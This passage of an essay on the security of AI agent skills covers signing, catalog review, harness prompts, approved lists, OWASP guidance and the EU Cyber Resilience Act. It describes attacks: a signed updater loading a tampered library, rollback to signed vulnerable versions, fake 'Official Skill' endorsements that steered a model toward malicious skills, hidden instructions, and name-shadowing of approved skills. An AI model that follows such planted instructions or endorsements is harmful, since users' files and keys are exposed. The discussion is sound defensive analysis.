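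Attackers can also exploit genuine signatures. TrojanPony's skills contained the real, signed updater for Notepad++, which loaded an altered library from the same folder. A signature on a skill therefore has to cover every file in it. Badhe and Tiwari describe another attack, which replaces a repaired skill with an older, vulnerable version that the publisher signed. That signature is still valid, so the harness also has to check that the version is not older than the one it replaces.

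Users and agents need to see the result of the check separately from the author's own claims. In one of Badhe and Tiwari's tests, a model chose among five skills, including a malicious one to which the researchers had added invented endorsements such as "Official Skill". The model picked the malicious skill 45.6% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice if only one of the five was malicious. Removing such claims before the model saw them cut the rate to 8.7%. The paper names two different Gemini models for this experiment, so it is unclear which one produced these results. A simple remedy for false endorsements is for the harness to show "signed by" in a field that the skill's author can't edit.

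### Review by the catalog

Badhe and Tiwari also measured how much a catalog would gain by reviewing skills before admitting them. They submitted six kinds of malicious skill to a simulated catalog. Three had a formal defect, such as a missing signature or files changed after signing. The other three could look formally correct but deceived the reader, for example with hidden instructions.

| Review before admission | Malicious skills admitted | Benign skills rejected |
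|---|---|---|
| Rules, including signature checks | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The first row is close to what we would expect if the six kinds were about equally common and the rules caught every formal defect but no deception. If the rules and the model had missed skills independently, about 23% would have passed both checks. Only 7.9% did, so the two mostly missed different skills, which is a good reason to combine them.

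However, wrong rejections are a serious problem. If 1,000 honest authors submitted skills, this review would turn away 200 of them. If all 200 appealed and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each appeal, the appeals would take 50 hours. A catalog could reduce wrong rejections by sending doubtful skills to a person instead of rejecting them, but someone would then have to review those skills before publication.

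Catalogs also need to keep reviewing skills after admitting them. Badhe and Tiwari treat each update as a new submission, which would have sent the Paperclip skills back for review when their contents changed on 11 July. A catalog such as skills.sh, which links to other people's repositories, could apply this rule only if it tied each approval to a fixed commit or kept its own copy of the files.

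No catalog has a record of which accounts a user has connected to her agent or which other skills she has installed. So a reviewer could correctly approve both skills in the earlier email example without seeing the danger of combining them.

### Prompts from the harness

The harness is better suited to questions about a particular user's situation. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. When the agent invokes a skill that the user created or installed, Zed prompts her to allow or deny it. She can set a default for skills she always trusts. If someone sends her a link to a skill, Zed writes nothing to disk until she saves it.

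A prompt shown when an agent is about to use a skill can alert the user to one she installed months ago and forgot, or one unrelated to her request. It is little help when the skill fits the request, because the name will look right whatever the files contain. If she sets a default for a trusted skill, the harness should prompt her again when the skill's contents change.

Frequent prompts also lose their effect. Pandey and colleagues cite a study that used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments and found that people grow used to security warnings. They doubt that repeated installation warnings would be enough on their own. A harness should therefore save its prompts for actions with consequences, such as sending a file or using a key for the first time.

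### Private catalogs and approved lists

Companies can avoid some of these decisions by letting their agents use only skills that someone in the company has accepted. According to Jones, Block's engineers share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, and use them with several agents. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, employees submit skills through the note-taking tool Notion, and a person reviews each one before it goes to colleagues' agents.

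A reviewer inside the company has an advantage over a public catalog because she can ask the author what a script is for and knows which accounts the agents use. She can also distribute corrections. According to Jones, the company BetterFutureLabs updates its code-review skill whenever a review finds a recurring problem that the skill missed. A bad update would reach everyone the same way, so updates need as much review as new skills.

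Anthropic offers administrators a simpler tool. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, they can provide skills to the whole organization, according to @IT's *Claudeの「Agent Skills」がMCPと同様、オープン標準に どんな便利スキルがある？* (2026). The skills are on by default, but users can turn them off individually. This is a convenient way to distribute approved skills, but an agent with a shell and an open network connection can still copy others from GitHub. To make an approved list binding, the operator has to block the public sources or have the harness refuse anything that isn't on the list.

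Even a binding list can fail if it contains only names. According to the guide for harness makers, a project's skill commonly overrides a user's skill of the same name. Suppose a company approves a skill named "code-review" and installs it for every developer. One of them opens a project from the internet that has its own "code-review", and her harness loads the project's version, whose name is on the approved list. The guide recommends logging a warning when this happens, but that helps only if someone reads the log. It would be safer to list the fingerprint of each approved skill and refuse any skill whose files don't match.

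The guide also recommends a shared folder, .agents/skills, that several harnesses search. An operator who approves a skill for a tightly restricted agent may also make it available to an agent with much broader access on the same computer. The approval should name the agent as well as the skill.

A private catalog takes staff time to run and goes out of date if nobody maintains it. An employee who has to wait two weeks for a useful skill may also bypass the catalog and install the skill on her own laptop, where the company has no record of it. A small company without a security team could start with a short list of skills from publishers it already relies on.

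### Guidance and law

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software risks, has published an Agentic Skills Top 10, now in version 1.0. Pandey and colleagues compared their findings with this list and two older ones, and judged the OWASP Skills list the least mature of the three. By August the list's whitepaper and online repository no longer matched, so operators who say they follow the list should record which of the two they used.

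Several of the protections recommended in the OWASP list also assume that a reviewer can inspect a list of the skill's permissions, but the skill standard doesn't require one. An operator can still use the OWASP list to decide what to look for, though she would have to work out the permissions herself to apply those protections.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products with digital elements, but how far it covers skills is unsettled. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, a year before the skill format appeared. The Act defines software as computer code, which fits a skill's scripts but may not fit a skill that contains only natural-language instructions. It also largely exempts free and open-source software whose maker earns no money from it, so a hobbyist's free skill is probably exempt. A company that sells an agent with built-in skills is probably responsible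 for them as part of the product.

The Act also leaves unclear whether a company-run catalog of free skills has a distributor's duties. Under its introductory text, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as placing it on the market, but a host that supplies software as part of a commercial activity can have those duties.

### Open or reviewed catalogs

The case for open publishing is strongest for specialized skills. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from the open-source office at George Washington University, describes a skill for preparing research budgets written by Duncan Brown, a professor at Syracuse University. The skill uses the university's cost rates and the salary cap of the US National Institutes of Health. A catalog's reviewer could check whether the skill steals passwords but would struggle to check the rates. If a rate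 changed, a slow review of the update would leave researchers using the old one.

Reviewed collections also tend to start with well-known companies. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise agent skills and opens the standard* reports that Anthropic opened its directory with skills from partners including Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Notion, Stripe and Zapier. These companies are easy to identify and have staff to answer a reviewer's questions. If a catalog wrongly rejects a fifth of legitimate skills, a large company will probably appeal, but a hobbyist may give up. ChatGPT Plugins required review and attracted few developers, although review was only one of several ways it differed from the formats that replaced it.

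The case for review is that a catalog can check a skill once for everyone. If 10,000 people each spend 15 minutes reading a skill before installing it, they spend 2,500 hours on work that one reviewer could do in 15 minutes. In practice, most won't read it, and many couldn't judge a script if they did. Open publishing therefore leaves the hardest part of the work, checking the skill, to the least experienced users.

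Review seems to me more necessary for a public catalog that agents search by themselves than for a website where a person follows a colleague's link.

Such a catalog could let anyone publish a skill but keep it out of agents' search results until it passes a check. Brown's colleagues could then install his corrected budget skill the same day, while an agent searching for "video transcript" would see only reviewed skills.

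A catalog could also review the skills with the most dangerous access most closely. Pandey and colleagues recommend that people read the skills that can both use passwords or keys and send data out. They found 397 of these among 6,309 listings, few enough to read by hand. At the same rate, a catalog of a million skills would have about 63,000, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take nine people a year. The companies behind the largest catalogs could hire that many reviewers, who could begin with the skills that people install most. New authors would wait longer for review, and their skills would reach few agents in the meantime.
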